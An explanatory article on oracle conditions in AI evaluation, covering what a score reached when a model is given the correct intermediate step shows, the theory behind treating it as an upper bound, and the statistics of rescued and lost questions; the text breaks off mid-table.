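# Oracle Upper Bounds in AI Evaluation: What a Score Reached with Correct Intermediate Information Does and Does Not Show

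## What it means to hand a model the correct intermediate step

Many AI evaluation tasks take more than one step. A model that answers a question about a company's accounts has to find the right figure, decide what to do with it and do the calculation. A wrong final answer does not show which step went wrong, so evaluators often run the test again and supply the correct result of one step. Researchers call the source of that result an oracle, after an older computing term for a device that always returns the right answer. They often report the second score as an upper bound, meaning the best the system could do if it performed that step perfectly, and attribute the remaining errors to the other steps.

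### A worked example

Suppose a ferry company publishes a table showing how many passengers each of its 40 routes carried in 2023 and 2024. The harbor at Skarvik charges the company 1.15 euros per passenger but waives the charge for the first 10,000 passengers each year. A model is given the table and this rule, and is asked how much the company owed Skarvik for 2024. The Skarvik row shows 46,820 passengers for 2023 and 48,260 for 2024, so the answer is (48,260 − 10,000) × 1.15 = 43,999 euros.

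On its own, the model reads the 2023 column by mistake, takes 46,820, does the rest correctly and answers 42,343. The evaluator then repeats the question with one line added, "The Skarvik route carried 48,260 passengers in 2024", and the model answers 43,999. In a third run, the evaluator withholds the figure and supplies the procedure instead: take the 2024 passengers, subtract 10,000, multiply by 1.15. The model reads the 2023 column again and answers 42,343. The procedure did not help because the model was already applying it correctly. A different model that leaves out the exemption would need the procedure, because given only the figure it would multiply 48,260 by 1.15 and answer 55,499.

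Real tests average over many questions. Write *x* for a question together with everything that normally comes with it (here the table and the rule), and *z* for the correct intermediate result that the evaluator adds. The run with *x* alone is the **unassisted condition**, and *A*(*x*) is the share of questions the model gets right in it. The run with *z* added is the **oracle condition**, with accuracy *A*(*x*, *z*). Two quantities follow:

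- **oracle gain** = *A*(*x*, *z*) − *A*(*x*)
- **remaining error** = 1 − *A*(*x*, *z*)

With 100 questions of the ferry kind, the results might look like this.

| What the evaluator adds | Right answers out of 100 | Oracle gain | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 | | |
| The right figure | 81 | 29 points | 19% |
| The right procedure | 60 | 8 points | 40% |

The steps that produce *z* are **upstream**, and the steps that use it are **downstream**. Which steps are upstream depends on what the evaluator supplies. When *z* is the figure, looking it up is upstream, and choosing and doing the sum are downstream. When *z* is the procedure, choosing the sum is upstream, and looking up the figure is downstream along with the arithmetic, because the model still has to do both. The 40% in the last row therefore includes misread columns, not just arithmetic errors.

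Bolourani, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TableRouter*, ran a close counterpart of this example. They took 45 questions about large tables (41 counts and four sums) and gave three small language models exactly the rows that determine each answer. Qwen2.5-7B got 40.0% right. When they added statistics computed from the same rows, its accuracy doubled to 80.0%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 37.8% to 71.1%. Qwen3.5-9B rose only from 86.7% to 93.3%, but it had little room to improve. Bolourani and colleagues describe the difference between the two runs as one between "evidence access" and "evidence use". For a counting question, however, the added statistic may simply be the answer, as they acknowledge, in which case the second run removes nearly the whole task and not just one step.

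When evaluators apply an oracle only to questions a model has already failed, they also need to rerun those questions without the oracle, because the model may get some right on a second attempt. Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChemExplain*. Their benchmark asks which visible feature of a molecule best explains an observed chemical effect, and GPT-5.4 missed 140 of 600 questions. When they reran those 140 with the original prompt, the model got 21 right. When they supplied correct descriptions of the structure and the relevant chemistry, it got 51 right. The oracle gain on these questions is therefore 30 out of 140, or about 21 percentage points, rather than the 36 that a comparison with the first run would suggest.

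A gain can also be negative. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) gave models physics problems with diagrams, then replaced each diagram with a correct description written by a person. LLaMA-4 Maverick averaged 39.2% with the diagrams and 38.5% with the descriptions. When it described each diagram itself and worked from its own description, it averaged 36.0%. In an **own-plan condition** like this one, the model writes the intermediate result, whether a plan or a caption, and then uses it in the same format as in the oracle condition. The differences are small and may be noise. If they are real, working from its own descriptions lowered the model's score by about three points, and correct descriptions recovered most of that loss, which the gain of −0.7 points alone does not show.

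### What evaluators supply

Six kinds of intermediate result recur in this literature.

- Evidence: Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, restrict a search through company filings to the right filing, or to the right pages of it.
- A plan: *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) puts a plan written by one language model in front of a math problem that another model has to solve.
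- An algorithm: *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tests models on set arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps.
- A description of an image: Jaiswal and colleagues use captions written by people in place of physics and geometry diagrams.
- A place in the code: Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, tell a programming agent which files, functions and lines the reference fix changes.
- A conclusion: Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026), in *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, supply the facts that lead directly to a technical-support answer, so that the model has only to write it up.

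Some intermediate steps are much closer to the final answer than others. Tsunokake and colleagues ran the same ten support questions three times, giving the model different information each time. In the first run it got no intermediate information. In the second it got relevant passages from the product manuals, and in the third it got the conclusions that follow from those passages. They attribute the difference between the first two runs to recalling facts, the difference between the second and third to reasoning over those facts, and any remaining shortfall in the third to composing the answer.

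How sure an evaluator can be that *z* is correct also varies. Chen and colleagues had a chemist who did not know the labeled answers check all 440 of their structural descriptions, then had a second expert recheck them, and the two revised 22 in total. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* takes its plans from the language model Sonnet rather than an answer key and attributes 16% of failures to incorrect plans, so "oracle" is a generous term for them.

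### Other things that go by the same name

Machine-learning papers also use "oracle" for the score a system would get if someone with the answer key picked the best of its many attempts. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a paper on planning software for driving, reports this "oracle-best" score alongside the score of the candidate the planner chose. One variant of the planner raised the oracle-best score by about one point in each of five training runs, while the score of its chosen candidate fell by about 0.2, so the variant produced better options but was worse at choosing among them. This measurement uses the answer key only after the system has made its attempts, whereas an oracle condition gives the system correct information beforehand.

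The word "oracle" can also refer to a training set-up with privileged labels, which gives the finished model no help at test time. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) matches photographs to captions without learning from paired examples. Its "oracle" is a version whose training may use the knowledge that several captions describe the same photo. That version ranked the right caption first for 24.6% of test images, while a version trained instead on descriptions that a language model had imagined from a single caption reached 30.9%. A different training set-up can beat this kind of oracle without contradiction.

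Software engineers use "oracle" in a third, older sense. A test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is correct, often a suite of tests, and it plays no part in producing that output. In Li and colleagues' study, the benchmark's tests determine whether an agent's repair counts as a success. In one oracle condition, the agent also receives the tests that expose the bug and the command to run them, so the same file is used both to guide the repair and to check it.

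### Origins in computer vision

Around 2011, computer vision researchers developed the practice of diagnosing a system by replacing its intermediate results with correct ones. Recognition programs at the time consisted of several separately built stages. Parikh and Zitnick (2011), in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, studied a program that found people in photographs. It extracted visual features, detected body parts, scored how plausible the parts' relative positions were, and removed duplicate detections. They replaced these stages, one at a time and in combination, with paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. For part detection, ten workers looked at each small image patch and chose whether it contained a head, torso, arm, hand, leg or foot, some other part of a person, or no person.

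On the harder of two image collections, the fully automated program had an average precision (a detection score between 0 and 1) of 0.46. Using human labels for the parts raised the score by as much as 0.24. Having people handle duplicates and context added as much as 0.15, and having them judge the parts' positions made no consistent difference. Part detection was therefore the weakest component. Parikh and Zitnick called their estimates of the possible gains lower bounds because distracted crowdworkers make mistakes that a perfect component would not.

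In a companion paper, *Human-Debugging of Machines*, Parikh and Zitnick turned the procedure into a general method. They insist that people must receive the same information as the component they replace, so the workers saw each patch alone and in random order, without the surrounding scene. Many current oracle inputs break that rule. For example, the code locations in Li and colleagues' study come from the finished repair, which no program searching for the bug could have consulted. An answer key like this may contain information that no amount of competence could have found, so it may be a less reliable guide than a human stand-in to what competent work on that step would achieve.

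Others applied the approach to different tasks, including photo captioning. In object detection, the dataset's own annotations served as the stand-in. In *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, Borji (2020) assumed that finding objects was a solved problem and had a strong classifier name what was inside the true box around each object in the test images. On the COCO collection of everyday scenes, this scored 78.2%, against 46.9% for the best full detector. He also trained the classifier on true boxes, so his bound combines an oracle condition with training on true labels.

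### Two questions about the score

One reason to run these tests is to estimate how much a better upstream step would improve the score, and the oracle gain bears on that question. Kobeissi and Langlais use "headroom" in this sense, for the gap between ordinary search and search inside the right filing, which indicates what better page-finding might add. Li and colleagues compared five kinds of information about a software bug to advise developers where to put their effort. The tests that expose the bug helped most, and the list of existing tests that must keep passing helped least. The order held when they repeated the comparison with information that a stronger model had found itself. That check matters for a forecast because no real upstream step will be as good as an answer key.

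The second question is what the model can do once it has the right information, which people judge from *A*(*x*, *z*) itself and from the remaining error. *TableSeek* (2026), which gives models the correct table without any search, takes the resulting scores to reflect their "intrinsic ability to understand and reason over table content". Chen and colleagues argue similarly from the remaining errors. They classified 100 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers as blaming the wrong feature of a molecule, and the model still missed 81 of those questions when given both the structure and the chemistry. They conclude that weighing one explanation against another is a separate difficulty.

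This second reading requires a stronger inference from the score than the first, because it also assigns a cause to the remaining errors. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave a model "golden crops", close-ups that people had chosen to make the relevant detail plainly visible, and accuracy was 68.0%. The paper attributes the other 32% to limits in the model's reasoning. As an example, it gives a clear crop of four orange rectangular structures, of which the model counted three. That could be a failure of reasoning, or the model may not have seen the fourth structure properly, and the score would be the same either way.

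## In what sense the resulting score is an upper bound

In the ferry example, the model answered 81 of 100 questions correctly once the evaluator supplied the right passenger figure. People draw three different claims from a score like that:

- (a) a measurement: the downstream steps reach 81% when they receive the correct figure in this form
- (b) a forecast: if someone perfected the lookup, the whole system would rise to 81% and no further
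- (c) a limit: this model cannot do better than 81% on these questions

The score directly supports the measurement, supports the forecast only under further assumptions, and does not support the limit. "Upper bound" describes the forecast at best, but readers easily take it to mean the limit.

### What the score measures

The measurement holds for one model, one set of questions and one way of writing down the correct result. *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (2026) keeps to this narrow reading, describing its results as measuring "diagnostic recoverability, not superiority over an existing inference system". Supplying three models with verified information about the instances in a multi-image task raised their accuracy by 54.6 points on average, with gains of 36.1 points for GPT-4.1, 52.8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 75.0 for GPT-4.1-mini. Models that were weaker on their own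 gained more, so the average depends on which models were tested as well as on the task.

Even a single model can have several oracle scores. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a study of how models answer from conflicting documents, supplies the same correct annotations to models before and after fine-tuning (further training on the task), so each version has its own oracle score.

### Why correct information seems safe

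The idea that correct information can only help has a basis in decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of this result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

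For questions with right and wrong answers the proof is short. Let *p*(*j*, *k*) be the probability that the information turns out to be *k* and that *j* is the right answer. Without the information, the decision-maker has to settle on one answer for every case. The best such answer is right with probability

maxⱼ Σₖ *p*(*j*, *k*)

With the information, the decision-maker can choose a different answer for each *k*, and is right with probability

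Σₖ maxⱼ *p*(*j*, *k*)

The second quantity cannot be smaller than the first, because the single answer that is best overall is still available for every *k*, and the best answer for that *k* is at least as good. A person who learns something can always ignore it. If answers are not simply right or wrong, the same argument works with payoffs weighted by probability in place of *p*(*j*, *k*).

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the argument with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse earns $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, so each bet loses 50 cents on average and the best choice is not to bet. Now suppose one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain and the other a 3/4 chance in sunshine. Someone who reads an accurate weather forecast first and bets on the favored horse earns 25 cents on average.

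In 1951 the mathematician David Blackwell proved a more general result about any two sources of information, which he called experiments. If adding noise to one source reproduces the other, every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the first, whatever the decision. The converse is also true. A question together with the correct intermediate result *z* is at least as informative as the question alone, because anyone can delete *z*, and at least as informative as the question together with the system's own attempt at *z*, because an ideal reasoner could reproduce that attempt from the question. For such a reasoner, the oracle score would therefore be an upper bound on what any upstream step working from the question could achieve.

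But an ideal reasoner would often gain nothing from the oracle. The ferry table already contains the Skarvik figure, so repeating it adds no information in Blackwell's sense. The model can gain 29 points in that example only because it fails to use all the information it already has, so it is not the ideal decision-maker that the theorem assumes.

### The premise that models break

Good's proof assumes that the information is free and that the decision-maker maximizes expected payoff and updates by conditionalization. Conditionalizing means that after learning a fact, they adopt the probabilities they previously held on the supposition that it was true. Neth argues that the proof also requires them to be certain they will update this way, since people who suspect they might mishandle a piece of news can rationally decline to hear it. He also notes Good's 1974 point that the argument fails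 when one person decides whether someone else should learn more before choosing, as an evaluator does when adding *z* to a model's prompt.

A language model does not satisfy the updating premise. Training fixes how it maps input text to output text, and nothing guarantees that adding a true sentence to the input will change its answer by the right amount, or that the model will disregard a sentence it cannot use. It may therefore be unable to "ignore" *z* in the way the proof requires. One study of table reasoning found that a correct plan can bring no gain.

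Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, works out how imperfect updating can make true information harmful. Suppose a bet pays 20 if some claim is true and loses 30 if it is false. The bet is worth taking only if the claim is more than 60% likely, so someone who puts it at 50% declines. A weak but genuine signal should then raise their estimate to about 56%, which is still too low. If they overreact and raise it to 62.5%, they take the bet and lose about 1.9 on average, whereas without the signal they would have lost nothing.

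Someone who underreacts to information, say by moving only halfway from their old belief to the correct new one, is never worse off with information than without it, but can be worse off with more of it than with less. Whitmeyer compares two signals for the same bet. The coarser one either rules the claim out or raises its probability to 75%. In the second case, the underreacting person goes to 62.5% and rightly takes the bet, for an average gain of 5 over all cases. The finer signal splits the 75% case into a 62.5% case and an 87.5% case. In the 62.5% case, the person reaches only 56% and passes up a bet worth taking, so the average gain falls to about 4.6. A more detailed oracle input could therefore produce a lower score than a rougher one, even with a model that benefits from both.

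Whitmeyer proves that, among updating rules that distort the correct probabilities in a consistent way, only Bayes' law, the rule behind conditionalization, ensures that more information is never harmful and sometimes strictly better. Language models may not follow any rule in this class, so the theorem does not predict how often correct information will hurt them, but it removes the general reason for assuming that correct information won't hurt.

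### An experiment with captions

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) measured these effects in a working system that captioned photographs in three stages. A Visual Detector chose words from a 1,000-word vocabulary to describe what it found in the image. A Language Model (a much simpler statistical model than today's) turned those words into 500 likely sentences without access to the image. A Caption Reranker then compared the sentences with the image and picked one. The developers had trained each stage separately.

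For 1,000 images, crowdworkers corrected the output of one stage, and the researchers then ran the later stages on the corrected output. To correct the detector, workers added objects and activities to its word list or removed them. For the language model, they removed sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense. They did this without seeing the photograph, because the model had no access to it either. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. Other workers then rated the final captions.

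| Stage that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions | Improvement relative to no correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual Detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language Model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three in sequence | 86.9% | 50% |

The improvements in the last column are relative. In percentage points, the three single corrections added 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker, but after the experiment Nushi and colleagues concluded that the reranker was the better place to start.

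Some corrections made captions worse. For one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". With a corrected word list, the program produced a worse caption, because the Language Model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues use the term **non-monotonic error** for this effect, in which improving one component's output can lower the quality of the whole system's output. One cause they describe is that developers have tuned a later component to suppress an earlier one's mistakes, so the later component may fail in new ways when those mistakes disappear.

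The effect also appeared in the averages, but it was small. Correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, slightly above the 68.0% from correcting both. Differences of about one point on 1,000 images could be chance, but an automatic caption score also fell when workers corrected only the activities. Nushi and colleagues trace the problem to the Language Model, which sometimes produced sentences such as "A woman holding an office" from a corrected list.

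Their second term, **entanglement**, describes components that influence one another so closely that nobody can assign an error to just one of them. The program's caption for another photograph mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had given "blender" a low score, but the Language Model still built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker chose that sentence. Correcting any of the three stages might have prevented the mistake. Entanglement also affects how to read an oracle score, because the effect of correcting one stage depends on the others. In 19.2% of the photographs, workers found no good caption among the reranker's top ten, so even a perfect choice among them could not have helped. The system reached 73.6% when workers corrected the reranker alone, and 86.9% when they had also corrected the earlier stages.

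### When the forecast holds

The forecast is correct only if the improved upstream step delivers the same content in the same form as the oracle did, and the rest of the system stays as it was during the test. The downstream steps must also perform no better with a flawed intermediate result than with the correct one; otherwise, the score could exceed the supposed bound. The object-only corrections in the caption study may be a small counterexample to this last condition.

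Many systems probably come close to meeting these conditions. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, report that a system's accuracy often rises when one module does better and the others stay fixed. Their method for choosing models relies on this pattern, though they acknowledge that its formal assumptions do not always hold. One of their test systems finds a task in a table of 200 entries and then solves it. The tasks look like "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task but got the comparison wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro made no mistakes in solving but sometimes retrieved the wrong task. Accuracy was perfect when Claude found the task and Gemini solved it. An oracle test of Gemini would have predicted this result correctly, partly because only one short line of text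 passes between the two steps.

The forecast is for a *perfect* upstream step, however, and developers can usually improve the step only somewhat. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that estimates depth from pairs of images and uses the estimates to detect cars. They trained the depth model with a different objective, which reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. Average precision then fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for one car detector and from 33.6 to 32.8 for another, even though they had retrained both detectors on the new estimates. With true depths, the same designs scored much higher, at 68.1 and 55.5. The new depth model was more accurate for nearby points and less accurate for distant ones, and most of the cars were far away.

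Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, found a similar gap between the oracle result and an attempted repair. Their customer-service agent rewrites the user's request, plans, chooses a tool (the router's job) and composes a reply. They replaced each module's output in turn with that of a stronger model and measured the change in a failure index, where lower is better. Replacing the router's output helped most. They then tried to improve the router by adding five corrected examples of past mistakes to its prompt. The index rose by 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.68 for Qwen3-32B, and barely changed for Llama 4 Scout. Adding such examples to the prompt of the request rewriter, the module whose replacement had helped least, lowered the index for all three models, although those improvements were not statistically significant on their own.

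In the same test, replacing the router's choice with the correct action lowered the index by about 2.0 for GPT-4o mini, so better routing would have helped. Yoon and Kim suggest that the later modules had adapted to the router's usual errors and coped badly when those errors changed. The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on a trend across three models and their measure of adaptation comes from the same tests that identified the router as the bottleneck. The added examples may instead have led the router to choose worse tools. Under either explanation, the developers could not have told from the oracle gain that this repair would backfire.

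### Why the model may still do better

If the oracle gain is negative, the oracle score is not an upper bound, because the model has already scored higher without the correct information than with it. This happened with LLaMA-4 Maverick on the physics diagrams, though the margin was small and may have been due to chance.

A positive gain doesn't establish a limit either, because the downstream steps can change. Suppose the ferry company's lookup program always reports 500 passengers too many, and a second program that calculates the charge has learned to subtract 500. When an evaluator supplies the true figure, the second program still subtracts 500 and gets every answer wrong, so its oracle score is zero. If its developers retrain it on true figures, it stops subtracting and gets every answer right.

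Wu and colleagues divide a two-step system's avoidable error into three parts. Upstream error arises when the first step's output lacks information the second step needs. Approximation error arises when the type of model used for the second step cannot represent the best way of using that output. Estimation error arises when the model could represent it but has not learned it from the available data. If the oracle input contains everything the second step needs, it removes the upstream error and leaves the other two. A different model might reduce the approximation error, and more or better training data might reduce the estimation error.

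Their own oracle scores changed a little when they changed the training of the downstream model, even though the true depths stayed the same. Training only on people within 20 meters raised one pedestrian detector's bird's-eye-view score with true depths from 63.0 to 64.3 and lowered the other's from 65.9 to 65.2.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without retraining, because a model may use the same facts better in another form. Anyone who treats a score of 81% as the model's limit assumes that nobody will find a better way to present the passenger figure or a better instruction for using it.

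### Errors that no model could avoid

Some of the remaining error may still be impossible to remove. If a ferry question did not specify a year, the charges for 2023 and 2024 would both be defensible answers, but the answer key might accept only one. In other tasks, the answer depends on facts that neither the question nor the oracle contains. The true ceiling is then Σₖ maxⱼ *p*(*j*, *k*) from Good's argument, with *k* now standing for everything the model receives. Suppose that 70% of traders with a certain visible history buy next and 30% sell, and that nothing else in the input distinguishes them. Then no model's expected accuracy on their next trades can exceed 70%.

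Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study a task of this sort in *BehaviorBench*. They reconstructed the trading histories of 2,000 accounts on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Models predict which side of a bet an account will end up holding, or whether its next trade will be a purchase or a sale. Without the account's history, accuracy was 53.13% for the final side and 52.85% for the next trade. With it, GPT-5.4 did best, at 73.20% and 75.38%.

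Yang and colleagues also ran oracle tests with stronger, more structured signals than the ordinary prompts provide, and used them to separate two kinds of failure. In an **interface failure**, the model could use more evidence about past behavior, but the prompt does not present it in a suitable form. In an **observability failure**, even strong signals cannot determine the answer, because the trade depends on something outside the record, such as a private strategy or a constraint on the trader's money.

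The ordinary results contain a clear sign of interface failure. GPT-5.4 predicted 75.38% of trade directions from a list of the account's recent trades, but only 69.11% from a written profile based on the same account's past behavior. For the final side of a bet, the profile gave better results than the list, 73.20% to 70.75%. If Yang and colleagues had tested only profiles, they might have attributed about six points of avoidable error in predicting trade direction to the unpredictability of traders.

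Observability failure is harder to establish from scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that when an oracle signal brings little improvement, the cause may be missing information, ambiguous labels or intrinsically hard cases. But a model that uses the signal badly would also improve little. They also found that many of GPT-5.4's errors recurred whether it received recent trades, a profile or examples from similar accounts. Hidden motives would explain that overlap, but so would a weakness in GPT-5.4 that affects all three formats. If another model or a person reliably answered some of those cases correctly from the same input, GPT-5.4's errors on them would be avoidable. If none did, it would still be unclear whether the errors could be avoided.

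## Counting gains, losses and remaining errors with one or several oracles

An oracle gain is the difference between two totals, and very different changes in the results on individual questions can produce the same totals. To see those changes, an evaluator has to compare each question's result with and without the oracle.

### Four outcomes for each question

A system can answer a question correctly both with and without the oracle, or incorrectly both times. A question it answers correctly only with the oracle is **rescued**, and one it answers correctly only without the oracle is **lost**. In the ferry example, supplying the right passenger figure raised the score from 52 to 81 out of 100. The counts behind those scores might look like this.

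| | Right with the figure | Wrong with the figure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 49 | 3 (lost) | 52 |
| Wrong without it | 32 (rescued) | 16 | 48 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

Both quantities from the start of the report follow from these cells:

- oracle gain = rescued − lost = 32 − 3 = 29
- remaining error = lost + wrong in both = 3 + 16 = 19

The totals of 52 and 81 would be the same if the model had gained 29 correct answers with the figure and lost none, or gained 48 and lost 19. In the second case, the 19 remaining errors would all be on questions the model answered correctly without the figure, so none would be good evidence of something the model cannot do. Likewise, a net gain of zero could mean that nothing changed, or that the model gained 20 correct answers and lost 20 others.

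Lost questions need a different explanation from questions the model gets wrong in both conditions. The model has already completed every step of a lost question once, so the cause may be the added text, how the evaluator scored the answer, or chance.

### How chance fills the cells

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* without the oracle and *q* with it, and the evaluator runs each condition once. The probabilities of the two kinds of change are

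- rescued: (1 − *p*) × *q*
- lost: *p* × (1 − *q*)

The probability of a rescue minus the probability of a loss is *q* − *p*, so the gain is correct on average, but the separate counts are misleading. Suppose the model answers each question correctly half the time both without the oracle (*p*) and with it (*q*). The oracle then has no effect, but each of the four outcomes has a probability of one quarter. With 100 such questions, the evaluator would see about 25 rescued, 25 lost and 25 wrong in both conditions. Someone might conclude that the model cannot answer those last 25 even with help, although it answers each of them correctly half the time.

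Variation of this sort is common. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several programming agents ten times each on the same 500 software repairs. The gap between an agent's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Some variation remained even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. Small differences in how the hardware groups and rounds its calculations can still change a word early in a run and lead the agent to try a different solution.

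One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. On about 37% of the tasks, therefore, five attempts would include both successes and failures. If an evaluator compared one run without the oracle to one run with it, any of those tasks could count as rescued or lost by chance, whatever information the evaluator had supplied.

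### Repeated runs and paired tests

The simplest remedy is to run each question several times in both conditions and record how often the model gets it right. Some evaluators instead take a majority vote over three runs, which makes the result more stable for questions the model usually gets right or usually gets wrong. The vote doesn't help with a question the model answers correctly half the time, because the majority is then also right half the time.

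The evaluator also has to judge whether the difference between the numbers of rescued and lost questions is larger than chance would produce. For results that are either right or wrong, the standard method is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. If the oracle had no effect, each of these questions would be as likely to be rescued as lost. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

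Chen and colleagues used this test in their chemistry study, with a rerun of the original prompt as the baseline and a majority vote over three runs in every condition. A chemist had already sorted the models' wrong answers by apparent cause and attributed ten of GPT-5.4's errors to misreading the molecule. Compared with the rerun, correct descriptions of the structure rescued six of those ten and lost none. A fair coin lands the same way six times in a row with a probability of 0.031, so the effect is probably real despite the tiny sample.

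For the 100 errors in which GPT-5.4 had blamed the wrong feature, supplying the structure and the chemistry together rescued ten questions and lost five (*p* = 0.30). With 15 changed questions, a split of at least 12 to 3 was needed to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. The information may still have helped moderately, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2.5 to +12.5 points.

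Chen and colleagues drew these counts only from questions the model had failed, so the counts cannot show whether an oracle harms answers that were originally correct. To check this, they added 100 control questions that GPT-5.4 and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had both answered correctly. GPT-5.4 got 96 right on the rerun and 96 or 97 with the various oracles, while Qwen3-VL-8B got 92 right on the rerun and 92 or 93 with the oracles. Without the rerun, GPT-5.4's drop from 100 to 96 might have looked like harm from the oracle.

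More runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes **prediction noise**, which arises because a model answers the same question differently from run to run, from **data noise**, which arises because the evaluator happened to use these questions and not others of the same kind. If the evaluator runs each of *N* questions *K* times in both conditions, the standard error of the gain is

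√[(*D* + *P*/*K*) / *N*]

Here *D* is the variance of the true gain across questions, and *P* is the variance of the difference between a single pair of runs on the same question, averaged over the questions. Repeating the runs reduces only the part due to *P*, whereas adding questions reduces both parts.

Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, with or without the oracle. Then *D* is 0 and *P* is 0.5, and the standard error is about 7 points with one run per condition and about 2 points with ten. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so a single pair of runs could easily show a 10-point gain even if the oracle has no effect.

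Matching the questions also lets a test detect smaller differences. Wang gives the example of two models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the evaluator treats the scores as coming from separate sets of problems, the difference must be at least about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. An oracle test can always use such a paired comparison, because the same model answers the same questions in both conditions.

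### Real changes behind an average of zero

Accuracy on some questions can change by more than chance explains, even when the average stays the same. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of meaningless invented words in front of benchmark questions. They collected 20 answers to each question without the extra text and 20 with it. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by 4.3 points on average and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth.

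Zhang and colleagues had already subtracted the change expected from chance. This correction matters because even 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in both conditions, its two measured rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. The researchers estimated the change expected from chance by repeatedly drawing from the answers given without extra text and treating the draws as if they came from different conditions.

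The invented words contained nothing relevant to the questions, so some questions in an oracle test may be rescued or lost for reasons unrelated to the oracle's content. An evaluator can check for this with a **control input**, text that resembles the oracle input but is wrong, shuffled or irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues found practically no correlation between models in which questions improved or got worse, so results from one model are a poor guide to which questions will change for another.

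### Combining several oracles

Many tasks have more than one step that an evaluator could correct. Suppose the ferry evaluator, who found 81 right answers with the figure and 60 with the procedure, then supplies both and finds 97. There are three common ways to analyze such results.

One way to count the gains is to measure each oracle alone. The figure oracle adds 29 points and the procedure oracle adds 8, for a total of 37, but using both adds 45. The extra 8 points probably come from questions where the model makes both mistakes, so neither oracle is enough by itself. This is a simple case of the entanglement described in the previous section.

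Another way is to add the oracles one after another. If the figure comes first, it gets credit for 29 points and the procedure for 16. If the procedure comes first, the procedure gets 8 and the figure 37. The credits now add up to 45 in either order, but the procedure looks twice as important when it is added second.

The third way is to test every combination. Two oracles require four conditions, including the one with no oracle, and *n* oracles require 2ⁿ. This takes more runs, but it shows which oracles help only alongside others.

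Testing oracles only one at a time can also lead evaluators to judge a faulty step to be sound. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) examined an investment program that contained no language model and traded in a simulated market. One component inferred whether the market was in a boom, stagnation or a crisis. A second, the generator, used that inference to produce scenarios of future returns, and a third chose the investments. Giving the generator the true state of the market changed the program's risk-adjusted return by 0.041 (95% interval ±0.153).

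The program was poor at recognizing the state of the market, but better recognition could hardly have helped, because even with the true state, the generator reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between booms and crises. Alzahrani therefore treats a null result for one component as unresolved, rather than as evidence that the component is good enough, whenever a later component could be hiding the benefit.

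### Why the order matters

Researchers in object detection had met the problem of correction order some years earlier. The standard analysis program for the COCO image collection removed one kind of error after another from a detector's output, keeping each correction in place, until the score reached 100. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, showed that this method makes the errors removed last look more important. The program removed "background" errors, where the detector had drawn a box around nothing of interest, second to last. When they analyzed the same output with background errors swapped with classification errors, where the box was right but the label was wrong, background errors appeared much less important and every other kind appeared more important.

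Part of the explanation is how precision, the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, is calculated. If a detector draws 150 boxes, of which 50 are correct, 50 have the wrong label and 50 contain no object, its precision is 33%.

| Order of correction | After the first correction | After the second | Credit to background errors | Credit to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
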